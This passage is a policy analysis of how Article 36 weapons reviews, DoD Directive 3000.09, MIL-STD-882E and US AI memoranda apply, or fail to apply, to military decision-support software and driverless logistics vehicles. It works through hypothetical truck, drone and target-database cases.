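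States with review procedures have begun to compare them. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting that Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025, where government experts described how they review autonomous weapons and AI-enabled capabilities. Such meetings may help states that already want to do reviews well, but they put little pressure on other states.

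The United States never joined the Protocol, so Article 36 could bind it only as customary international law, which forms when states widely follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The US says it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law" and reviews new weapons as a matter of its own policy. American lawyers also review specific operations, according to a US statement that the CCDCOE reproduces, but these reviews depend on the accuracy of the target file. Israel, which is also outside the Protocol, calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means, but does not say they are a customary duty.

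The argument for a customary duty starts from the number of parties to the treaty. International courts have sometimes treated very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom, especially when an earlier treaty contained a similar rule. Buchan cites the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 as such a forerunner. That reading seems generous, since in the passage Lawand and colleagues quote, the signatories only reserved the right to reach an understanding about future inventions. Buchan identifies two larger problems. Most parties do not appear to carry out the reviews they promised, and only Israel and the US are known to conduct reviews without being parties. The second problem matters because the practice of states outside the treaty counts for a great deal. Assaad and Dorsey nevertheless consider the duty arguably customary.

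Buchan prefers to derive the duty to review from the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which do bind the United States and require states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the laws of war. On this argument, a state can hardly do that if it gives its soldiers equipment without checking whether they can use it lawfully. The ICRC made the same case in 2019. The resulting duty is narrower than Article 36 because it applies only before forces use the item and covers only the laws of war. This is the better argument because it does not depend on showing that states feel bound by a duty that most of them neglect. But it would not settle whether the Maven Smart System counts as a means of warfare, so the dispute about scope would remain.

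### What a review cannot do

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a review was any good. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the provision, notes that states need not show their reviews to anyone, that no international body oversees them, and that there are no agreed standards for conducting them. Some secrecy is justified, since a review may describe a weapon's weaknesses. But states can be more open, as Sweden and New Zealand are in letting the public request official documents, though Sweden withholds classified ones. Most governments would tell the public more than they do now if they announced only that lawyers had reviewed a targeting program.

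Software also changes after the review. British guidance calls for a further review after any change in a system's use or capability, and Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons over their whole life. Buchan thinks this goes too far and would require another review only when a change is material. Altering cyber-defence software so that it could pursue attackers into their own networks would qualify, but making a drone lighter and more fuel-efficient would not.

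Neither example resembles an ordinary software update, which changes a system's errors but not its function. Suppose the company in the drone case retrained its software, and the share of civilian vehicles it labelled as military fell from 2% to 1%, but the share for those with loaded roofs rose from 11% to 15%. The software would do the same job and mislabel a smaller share of civilian vehicles overall, but farmers carrying pipes would be in more danger. A reviewer could prepare for this by making the approval lapse if any of the measured error rates rose. Dutch reviewers can already require another review after a set period, although a date is a cruder trigger than a test result.

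A program can also pass its review and still contribute to unlawful attacks. Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of Article 36, because the main problem is how the Israeli military uses them. Buchan would address this by setting conditions on how a program is used. For Where's Daddy?, which leads forces to strike people at home, commanders would have to assess the expected civilian harm carefully before each attack and consider waiting until fewer civilians were present or using a less destructive bomb.

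Those conditions are good, but they mostly repeat what the law already requires of commanders. They would add more if they set requirements specific enough to verify, such as a minimum time for examining each target. Article 36 itself does not require anyone to check later whether soldiers follow them.

A review also does not assign blame, because approving or rejecting a system does not settle whether a later attack is lawful or whether anyone has committed a crime. The file might still help an investigator who could obtain it, since it would record what the army knew about the software and what it told commanders. In the drone case, a review that included the 11% figure would have made it hard for the purchasing office to rely on the 2% figure alone.

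### Would a broad reading swamp the reviewers?

The main practical objection to a wider reading is that armies use far more software than reviewers could handle. Sweden's delegation was completing two or three reviews a year when Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed it. If every program that influenced a military decision needed a review, reviewers would either fall years behind or start approving files unread. A rushed review could be worse than none, because it might lead commanders to trust the program more.

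Reviews need not all be equally thorough. Buchan accepts a light check while a state is only studying an idea, a more thorough one during development, and a short one at adoption if the earlier work was sound. Several states already vary how thorough their reviews are. When Belgium's commission cannot meet in time, legal advisers can make a quick assessment. The Netherlands leaves one-off decisions about tactics to the lawyer deployed with the unit, and by 2017 its commission had formally reviewed only one method of warfare.

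A hypothetical army that uses 300 decision-support programs and updates each of them four times a year would need about 50 full-time reviewers if each of the 1,200 updates took a reviewer two weeks. If a lawyer instead spent an hour screening each update and could exempt nine in ten from further review, 120 would remain. If 100 of those took two days each and 20 took two weeks each, two or three reviewers could do all the work, including the screening. The real numbers will differ, but the burden depends much more on the screening than on how many programs Article 36 covers.

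A light review can also be inadequate. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual thought that advice from a commander's legal adviser could replace a formal review of a cyber tool. Buchan doubts that this would work for complex AI, because a lawyer in the field may lack the technical knowledge and have no engineer to ask. This objection seems right for a program that nominates targets, but less of a concern for one that schedules meetings.

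Graded review also depends on who sorts the programs. If the purchasing office decides which ones a lawyer should review, the reviewers may never hear of a program like the drone's. Belgium's system is safer in this respect because a lawyer decides what falls outside Article 36, but it still relies on programme managers to notify that lawyer. An army could close this gap by sending its legal department a list of all its new software. Each entry would state what the program does and who acts on its output, so the entry for the drone's software would have mentioned strikes.

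## Whether DoD Directive 3000.09 reaches systems that are not weapons

Since Article 36 does not bind the United States, the best-known American check on military autonomy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles or to targeting software that runs separately from a weapon. If the army in the two invented cases were American, the directive would not cover the supply truck or the surveillance drone's recognition software. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days, but no new text appears to have become public by early December.

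### What the directive leaves out

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of Directive 3000.09, governs how the US military designs, buys, tests and uses autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Paragraph 1.1.b lists seven exclusions. Four concern munitions such as mines and unguided bombs. The other three are cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, and autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

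The 2012 version of the directive already excluded cyberspace systems and unarmed, unmanned platforms. The 2023 version added an exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems, though this probably just stated what the directive's title had always implied. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the new text, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The supply truck is both an unarmed platform and not a weapon system, so two exclusions apply to it. The directive's coverage depends on whether a system applies force, regardless of how dangerous it is to bystanders. It can therefore cover a device that only jams enemy radios but not a heavy truck that drives itself through a village.

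For the drone's software, the answer depends on what "weapon system" means, and the directive does not define the term. Its glossary refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which has long defined a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, people and means of delivery needed for self-sufficiency. A lawyer could argue that software that finds targets for a missile counts as related equipment, but the argument is weak for most software because a crew can fire the missile without it. In practice, people still think of a weapon system as the drone or munition that delivers the force, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

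The directive does not require anyone to record a decision that something is not a weapon system. If a purchasing office classes a program as ordinary software, a later investigator may find no record of that decision. By contrast, officials who exempt a weapon system from senior review are supposed to document the reason before development and again before fielding. A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a weapon system needs senior approval, but only on request.

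### The same software inside and outside a weapon

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator (cueing), rank the ones the operator selects, time the shot and guide the missile.

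Finding, identifying and ranking targets are also the main jobs of decision-support software, but the directive covers these functions only when they are part of a weapon system. Suppose the army in the drone case had installed the same recognition software in the armed aircraft's own camera. The software would mark the car, and the crew would look at it and decide to fire. The aircraft would then be a semi-autonomous weapon system, so the directive would apply, even though the software, its error rate and the need for a human decision had not changed.

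The difference matters because even a semi-autonomous weapon must pass rigorous tests in realistic conditions. Its display must be easy for trained operators to understand and give "transparent feedback on system status". Training must cover the limits of the system's autonomy, and testers must check later changes to the software. The purchasing office in the drone case could hardly have met these requirements while keeping the 11% error rate out of the manual. It might still have been able to hide the confidence scores, since "system status" could mean just whether the software is working.

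The Maven Smart System is the most important American example of separate targeting software. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the Pentagon decided in March 2026 to make Maven a program of record, which brings stable funding, and that every regional command was already using it. The decision made Maven a permanent part of US military operations but did not make it a weapon system.

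Even if the directive covered such software, it is meant to prevent a different kind of mistake, "unintended engagements", which the glossary defines as force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The strike commander in the drone case intended to hit that car but was wrong about what it was. The same is true of the Minab strike if, as the UN mission concluded, the school building was the intended point of impact.

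The glossary's definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, and a lawyer might try to fit a misidentified target there. But most of the directive is meant to keep weapons from doing things their users did not intend. Faulty decision-support software causes harm earlier, by leading users to base their intentions on false beliefs.

### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three top Pentagon officials. The directive includes a flow chart for deciding which ones, but the chart starts with a proposed weapon system, so someone must already have decided that the item is one. With that earlier question added, the steps are:

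1. Is it a weapon system, and does it avoid the other exclusions? If not, the directive does not apply.
2. Will forces use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon, or have senior officials already approved a version that is not substantially different? If so, it needs no new senior review.
3. Does it defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or mass attacks, under an operator's supervision and by attacking only objects? If so, it is exempt.
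4. Does it defend remotely piloted or driverless vehicles, again under supervision and by attacking only objects? If so, it is exempt.
5. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects? If so, it is exempt.
6. Otherwise, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research official's place, and the three must approve it again.

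If the officials refuse approval, the Pentagon may not develop or field the weapon. They must verify, among other things, that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they also check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. The weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment later change so much that the old approval no longer covers them.

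In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. A waiver removes the need for the approvals, but the directive's general testing requirements still apply. The directive sets no time limit on waivers, but Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each one to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

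The table applies these steps to the invented cases and to some variations on them.

| Version of the case | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| The supply truck as described | No. It is unarmed and not a weapon system. | No |
| The truck with a gun that a soldier aims and fires remotely | Probably, as a semi-autonomous weapon system | No. A person selects each target. |
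| The truck with a gun that shoots down drones by itself under supervision | Yes | No. It defends a driverless vehicle against objects. |
| The surveillance drone and its software as described | No. The drone is unarmed, and the software is not part of a weapon system. | No |
| The same software in the armed aircraft's camera, with the crew deciding | Yes, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system | No. The crew selects the target. |
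| An armed aircraft that fires on the software's label alone | Yes, as an autonomous weapon system | Yes, before development and before fielding |

Arming the truck would therefore bring it under the directive but might do little to protect pedestrians. The directive was written mainly to control weapons. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, and running someone over by accident is not an engagement in the ordinary sense. Testers would still have to check that the truck worked as expected in realistic conditions, which could expose the fault at dusk.

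The exemption for defending driverless vehicles is likely to become more important for logistics, because supply trucks near the front are obvious drone targets. An anti-drone gun fires only at objects, but its bullets or drone wreckage can land on people. The exemption makes sense when an attack leaves no time for a human to choose each target, but it is harder to justify for a truck passing through a village. The directive does not distinguish between these cases.

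### How often officials have used the review

The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many weapons have gone through senior review, how many it has rejected, or how many waivers it has issued. Before the 2023 revision, some people may not have known how to start a review. One observer quoted by Breaking Defense said it "wasn't necessarily clear what to do" or whom to approach. The revision named an office to receive requests and created the working group.

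*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, also states that there are no reports of the US deploying an offensive, fully autonomous weapon. The Pentagon has not directly denied doing so. The lack of reports suggests that few such weapons, if any, have completed the review and entered service. This inference does not cover secret programmes or weapons that officials approved for development but have not fielded.

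A weapon may also avoid the review because of how its users choose to operate it. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which the company says can carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision to attack. If the military never intends to use the drone in its more autonomous mode, it can treat the drone as semi-autonomous and skip the review. That is reasonable as long as the restriction holds in combat, when a jammed radio link gives soldiers a strong reason to let the drone decide whether to attack.

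Members of Congress may know more than the public about the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, because the defence act for fiscal 2025 requires reports on both. The following year's act requires those reports to cover legal reviews as well. Neither requirement extends to unarmed vehicles or to software outside a weapon system.

### Whether the legal review of weapons is wider

American weapons also go through a legal review under two other directives, 5000.01 on acquisition and 2311.01 on the law of war. This review covers more weapons than the senior review. A semi-autonomous missile or a supervised anti-drone gun may not need senior approval, but lawyers must still check it against all applicable domestic and international law. They must also review modifications. When a weapon needs senior approval, lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and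 a final one before fielding.

But the legal review still covers only weapons and weapon systems, not the "means or method of warfare" that Article 36 also covers. The armed services define those terms in their own regulations. A 2011 Navy instruction included devices intended to injure people or damage property, and the components they need to operate, but excluded ships and aircraft that merely carry weapons. The Army's 1979 definition was narrower and included only components that do the damage themselves. The services have since revised their rules, so the current wording may differ.

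Unlike Directive 3000.09, the legal review can include cyber tools. A 2011 Air Force instruction required lawyers to review software intended to disrupt or destroy an adversary's computer systems or data, but exempted software intended only to gain access and collect information. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* likewise says that not every cyber capability is a weapon and leaves the details to the services.

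These definitions do not cover the truck or the drone's software in the invented cases, because the truck is not intended to injure anyone and the software is intended to inform an analyst. If the army put that software in the armed aircraft's camera, the Navy's definition might cover the software as a component that the weapon needs, but the Army's older definition would not.

A wider definition alone would not make the legal review useful for such software. The manual's main tests resemble those in an Article 36 review, and a labelling program that correctly identifies 98% of civilian vehicles would pass them easily. Reviewers would need to ask about the program's failure rate in the places where soldiers will use it, and whether those soldiers know that rate.

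### The overdue update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the text every year. The update is meant partly to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". "AI systems" is broader than "weapon systems", so the Pentagon could use the memorandum to extend the directive to software that is not part of a weapon, but nothing in the memorandum requires this. The memorandum also calls for faster adoption of AI, which gives officials a reason not to add reviews.

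No new version of the directive appears to have been published. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described detailed plans on 2 December for a headquarters to run the military's drone programmes but did not mention a reissued directive. One article's omission is weak evidence, and the Pentagon may have finished a new version without releasing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new rules may be secret.

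The Pentagon cleared the 2023 directive for public release, and withholding its replacement would be a step backwards. Companies need to know which rules their software must meet, and allies have an interest in how American systems will operate on their territory. For now, the 2023 text is the best public guide, and outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon plans to say anything new about software.

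A separate change may affect targeting software more. In April the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that allows AI a larger role in choosing targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on internal documents. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) adds that humans initiate actions under the current rules, but the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control.

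Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making American policy look reckless, so its account calls for caution. But it also quotes a Pentagon official who said that the department's AI does not select or attack targets automatically and that commanders keep control of all decisions. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision followed several years of study.

Targeting doctrine guides how officers choose targets, whether or not a program they use counts as a weapon. It therefore applies to the use of Maven, while Directive 3000.09 does not, but it is a poor substitute for a rule that software must pass tests before anyone relies on it. If the US let software initiate attacks while a person watched and could intervene, the software and the weapons it commanded would closely resemble an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon system. The directive might then apply as written,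 as long as the Pentagon treated the software and the weapons as one system.

### Should targeting software count as a weapon system?

Writing for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the update to the directive should redefine "autonomous weapon system." They point out that the existing definition depends on what the human does, not on what the system is made of. They would count any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or in the software that commands one. Otherwise, they argue, the rules on testing and accountability would not cover the place where the lethal decision is made.

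Bondar and Mande draw their main evidence from Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Ukrainian forces use about 400 types of drone and depend on Ukraine's Delta software to coordinate them. Bondar and Mande want the US to build its own version quickly, test greater autonomy in exercises, and carefully evaluate how the software fails.

The argument is convincing for software that commands other systems. Suppose a program chooses ten buildings and sends a simple drone to each. Every drone hits only the building it was given, so a reviewer looking at one drone might class it as semi-autonomous. That would be a mistake, because the glossary defines an operator as a person and no person selected those buildings. A careful reviewer might avoid the mistake under the existing text, but the CSIS definition would make it much less likely.

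However, the definition would do little about software that gives advice. In the drone case, an analyst, a commander and an aircrew all had a chance to intervene after the software labelled the car. The Pentagon describes its own use of AI in similar terms. Even if officials accepted that such software was part of a weapon system, they would probably class the system as semi-autonomous. The testing and training rules would then apply, which would be a real gain, but the system would be exempt from review and approval by senior officials.

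The CSIS paper also contains a much broader version of the proposal, under which the directive would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read literally, that includes the software driving the supply truck and a program that schedules ammunition deliveries. This reading is probably not intended, since the paper's formal definition still requires the selection and engagement of targets. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two versions, because the broad one could send thousands of ordinary programs to a review designed for a few unusual weapons.

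Bondar and Mande cite NSPM-11 in support of their view, but they overstate the memorandum when they describe it as placing accountability at every level of command. The sentence they rely on concerns commanders' duties to avoid censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and to protect Americans' civil liberties, so it is weak evidence that the White House wanted a new rule about mistaken strikes abroad.

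A Just Security article favors keeping the directive's structure and clarifying its definitions. One concern is the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive 20 minutes later. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks or whether that requires a new human decision. If their attack then broke the laws of war, it would also be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would bear command responsibility.

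The article also says it is unclear where the directive would place AI agents that propose or carry out plans, and notes that in Iran AI has already helped with steps before and after anyone aims a weapon. It asks the Pentagon to say which systems belong in which category. Just Security and CSIS therefore disagree less than the headline suggests, since both want an answer about software, although CSIS offers its own while Just Security mostly leaves it to the Pentagon. Even an explicit statement that the directive excludes advisory software would be useful, because officials could no longer assume that someone had reviewed it as a weapon.

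Senator Ruben Gallego is more worried about the speed of the update. In a letter of 12 June (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), he warned that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to deaths among American troops, allies and civilians in countries that host US forces. He added that the US could lose access to bases and airspace after such an incident. An enemy might try to provoke one by manipulating a system that the US had fielded too quickly.

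Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' recommendations, and which civilian harm staff would handle these systems' risks. These are good questions, especially after the cuts to the civilian harm programme. But if the drafters kept the exclusions, neither a slower update nor a Senate provision to write the 2023 policy into law, reported by Small Wars Journal (2026), would bring advisory software under the directive.

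None of these proposals would change much for logistics systems. The formal CSIS definition would exclude the supply truck because it does not select targets. Just Security's clarifications cover only weapons and the software that supports them. Gallego did not ask about unarmed vehicles, although a driverless truck that killed a family could also turn a host country against American forces. Putting the 2023 text into law would probably make the exclusion of unarmed platforms harder to remove.

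If the Pentagon deleted that exclusion, along with the one for systems that are not weapon systems, three of its most senior officials would have to review cargo trucks using questions about targets and human judgement over force, which make little sense for trucks. The directive's requirements for realistic testing and for monitoring changes in use would suit the truck much better, and neither depends on the vehicle being a weapon. Testing might have led the army to fix the fault that occurred at dusk, and monitoring might have alerted someone when the battalion commander left the closed route. The directive takes its system-safety requirements partly from Military Standard 882E, which the Pentagon also applies to unarmed equipment.

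## Safety rules and AI policies that apply outside weapons review

The US military has a safety standard for all its equipment and several AI policies, which apply even when a system does not go through weapons review. The safety standard suits the supply truck well, because a named official must accept the remaining danger before anyone uses the vehicle. The AI policies suit targeting software better, but the White House withdrew the most detailed one in June 2026 and does not appear to have published a replacement. Europe's main AI laws do not cover purely military systems.

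### The military safety standard

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* explains how to find and reduce dangers in "any DoD system", armed or not. Its purpose is to prevent mishaps, meaning events that unintentionally cause death, injury or damage. Engineers must consider harm to the public as well as to soldiers. The process begins when a contract or call for bids requires the standard, so it may never begin if the purchasing office leaves that requirement out.

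Each hazard gets a rating for severity and another for probability. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million, so one death and 150 deaths get the same severity rating. Probability ranges from "frequent", for something likely to happen often in an item's life, down to "improbable". A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level.

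| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Engineers then try to lower the risk. The standard's order of preference is to design the hazard out, make the design safer, add protective devices, add warnings and, last, use procedures and training. Warnings and training, however extensive, do not allow engineers to record a hazard as eliminated.

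Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, an official must formally accept any remaining risk before people are exposed to it. The top acquisition official of the Army, Navy or Air Force signs for a high risk, a program executive officer for a serious one, and the program manager for anything lower. The Pentagon began replacing program executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives" in late 2025, so that title may be out of date. A representative of the system's users, equal in rank to the person signing, must agree to the more serious risks. The government and the contractor can both see a tracking record of the hazard, the measures taken and the acceptance.

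Software also gets a rating for how much control it has. The five categories are autonomous, semi-autonomous, redundant fault-tolerant (where independent safeguards or people must also fail before harm occurs), influential (where the software only informs a decision), and no safety impact. The more control the software has and the more severe the possible consequences, the more analysis and testing it needs.

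MIL-STD-882E is still the current edition of the standard, with one amendment. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as the latest version, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement issued in May, still cites 882E. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. They also describe a possible successor, 882F, which does not appear to have been published.

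Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for programmes to identify any civilian harm requirements that apply to their systems. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) traces the change to the 2022 civilian harm plan, which called for features in future weapons, such as a way to abort an attack after launch. The amended wording is not limited to weapons, but it mostly refers to requirements that other officials must write, and the Pentagon has since cut most of its civilian harm staff.

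### The supply truck in the matrix

Suppose the army in the truck case is American and its contract requires the standard. The truck can kill people, so the hazard counts as catastrophic. The probability depends on how often the truck meets someone at dusk and how often it fails to detect pedestrians, which it did in 3 of 200 trials, or 1.5%. The table assumes that every missed pedestrian dies unless the supervisor intervenes. It uses the standard's example thresholds, under which a lifetime chance of 10% or more is frequent, 1% to 10% is probable, and between one in a million and one in a thousand is remote.

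| Where the truck drives at dusk | Times in its life it must brake for someone | Lifetime chance of a death | Rating | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village roads | 50 | 53% | Frequent, so high risk | Top acquisition official |
| Village roads, with a supervisor who prevents nine in ten collisions | 50 | 7% | Probable, so high risk | Top acquisition official |
| Closed military routes | A one-in-50 chance of a single encounter | 0.03% | Remote, so serious risk | Program executive officer |

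The numbers of encounters are guesses, but the main result does not depend on them much. Even ten encounters on village roads would give a 14% chance of a death. The closed-route limit lowers the risk by one level, but it is only a procedure, the least preferred kind of safeguard under the standard. The official asked to sign would see that the purchasing office had declined to pay for a fix, and could insist on one or on software that prevents the vehicle from leaving the approved route.

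The process would therefore record who accepted the risk, when they signed, and what they knew. Signing makes that person accountable but does not make them guilty of anything, and having carefully accepted a known risk might even help their defence.

The record would also clarify the battalion commander's part. By sending the truck through the village, she raised the risk from serious to high, a level that only the top acquisition official could accept. But she had never seen the test results, and the standard is written for engineers and acquisition staff, not for officers choosing a route under shellfire. The programme office should have reassessed the risk after the near miss a week earlier, if anyone had told it. The villagers had no part in the process, because the user representative speaks for the military.

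The supervisor's emergency stop probably means the driving software is rated semi-autonomous instead of autonomous, but a potentially fatal hazard requires the most rigorous work under either rating. Engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software in depth. But they can tell little from reading the code of a program that learned to recognise pedestrians from examples. In a 2023 talk, Green noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning.

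### Why a wrong database entry fits poorly

The standard appears to cover databases, since its definition of software includes "computer data" and its definition of a system includes data and people. An engineer could therefore call an outdated target entry a hazard. The word "mishap" is harder to apply to the Minab school strike. System safety, like Directive 3000.09, mostly deals with equipment that does something its users did not want, and the missile that hit the school seems to have gone where planners sent it.

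It is also harder to say who owns a target entry than who owns a truck. A truck has a program manager, a design and a service life over which to estimate a failure rate. A target entry may pass from an intelligence agency to a regional command and then into another organisation's software, and it can become wrong without anyone editing it if the building changes. No official could sensibly sign for every entry, just as no weapons reviewer could check them all.

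A safety engineer, like a weapons reviewer, could still examine the database's design. A programme could list "old entries reach planners without a warning" as a hazard. If one entry in 1,000 were wrong and an army struck 1,000 of the listed targets on the first day of a war, it should expect about one mistaken strike that day. That would be a high risk, and the responsible official could demand a block on targets that nobody had checked recently. But applying the standard would require someone with authority over the whole chain, and each programme office might reasonably say that the fault lay in another office's data.

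The surveillance drone is an intermediate case between the truck and the database. Its software had a measured fault, and the users' representative would have seen in the tracking record that it mislabelled 11% of cars with loaded roofs. But the crew meant to hit the car, so a safety engineer might not call the deaths a mishap. The software also only gave advice, and the standard requires less analysis when independent safeguards could prevent the software from causing harm. The analyst, the commander and the aircrew all relied on the same label, even though they look like three independent safeguards.

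### From ethical principles to concrete rules

The Department of Defense adopted five AI Ethical Principles in February 2020. They apply to combat and non-combat uses, so they cover the truck and the drone's software. The first principle, "responsible", means that people exercise appropriate judgement and remain answerable for developing and using AI. "Equitable" means that they try to minimise unintended bias. "Traceable" requires staff to understand the technology and its data sources, "reliable" requires testing within defined uses, and "governable" requires the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended.

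The purchasing office in the drone case fell short on traceability when it removed the confidence scores and left the 11% figure out of the manual. But the principles include no rule on who must check the manual or what happens if it is incomplete.

The Biden administration supplied more of that detail in October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, set broad aims for using AI in national security while protecting human rights and safety. The accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set the practical rules. It covered AI in national security systems, except for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which it left to Directive 3000.09.

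The framework prohibited some uses and allowed others only under conditions. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, or to detect civilians near a target, without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff responsible for the estimates. The drone's software would almost certainly have fallen into a broader group of "high-impact" uses, which included any AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could significantly endanger human rights or safety.

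Before putting AI to a high-impact use, an agency had to document its purpose, benefits and likely failures, and could not go ahead if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. It had to test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, get an evaluation from someone outside the development team. Agencies also had to train operators in the system's "expected modes of failure", counter automation bias, and establish clear human accountability for decisions based on AI. An analyst in the drone case who had received that training should have known about the problem with loaded roofs.

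These rules also fit the database problem better than the safety standard does. Agencies had to assess both the training data and the data an AI system used in operation, including whether the source was reliable. An agency assessing software that ranked targets from an old list should have checked how old the entries were. But the duty applied only "to the extent practicable", and it would not have covered a planner who consulted the same list without AI.

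It is less clear which rules would have covered the driverless truck. The legal definition of a national security system includes systems critical to military missions but excludes routine logistics applications. A driverless truck in a war zone may be more than routine, but an official could argue otherwise. If the truck counted as routine logistics, the rules for ordinary federal AI would have applied, because under the framework every federal use of AI had to follow one set of rules or the other.

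The framework was still formally in force when the missile hit the school in Minab in February 2026. No public account establishes whether the Pentagon had applied it to Maven, so the strike is weak evidence about whether the rules worked, but it does show that their formal existence was not enough to prevent the harm. The framework also allowed waivers and gave outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

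### What replaced the framework

On 5 June 2026, NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 and "associated guidance", including the framework. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* said NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single suppliers.

EPIC, an American privacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 offers no equivalent framework. Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, were less critical in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, who was responsible for AI at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. Horowitz, who presented the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, sees more continuity than change but doubts that people will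 trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

Both views have some merit. NSPM-11 still requires testing, and it calls for systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions", which would be a useful test for an autonomous truck at dusk. But the old framework specified what an official had to record before using a risky system, whereas NSPM-11 leaves such instructions to later documents.

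The main replacement for the old rules was due on 3 September, three months after those rules ended. The White House had told the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the director of the Office of Management and Budget to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems. The policy was to include reporting requirements and match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. No replacement appears to have become public by early December, though officials may have issued one in secret.

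A new Pentagon instruction fills part of the gap. It took effect on 8 September, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Developers remain "fully accountable" for code that AI writes or changes, and a human must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Parts of the Pentagon must also set risk requirements for each AI-enabled capability, check its performance before deployment and keep monitoring it. Those last duties could help with both the truck and the drone, but they would do less about a target entry that an analyst typed years ago, because the entry is not code.

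### What commanders answer for

The "Accountability" section of NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable for ensuring that "these obligations are met at every level of command". The obligations are the rules on censorship, bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties in the section's first two sentences, so the section does not appear to cover a mistaken strike.

"These obligations" can only refer to the first two sentences, neither of which mentions civilian casualties, the laws of war or safety. A commander who used AI to spy unlawfully on Americans would breach the clause. Three people died in the drone case, but the strike commander would not be in breach because he did not censor anyone or invade an American's privacy.

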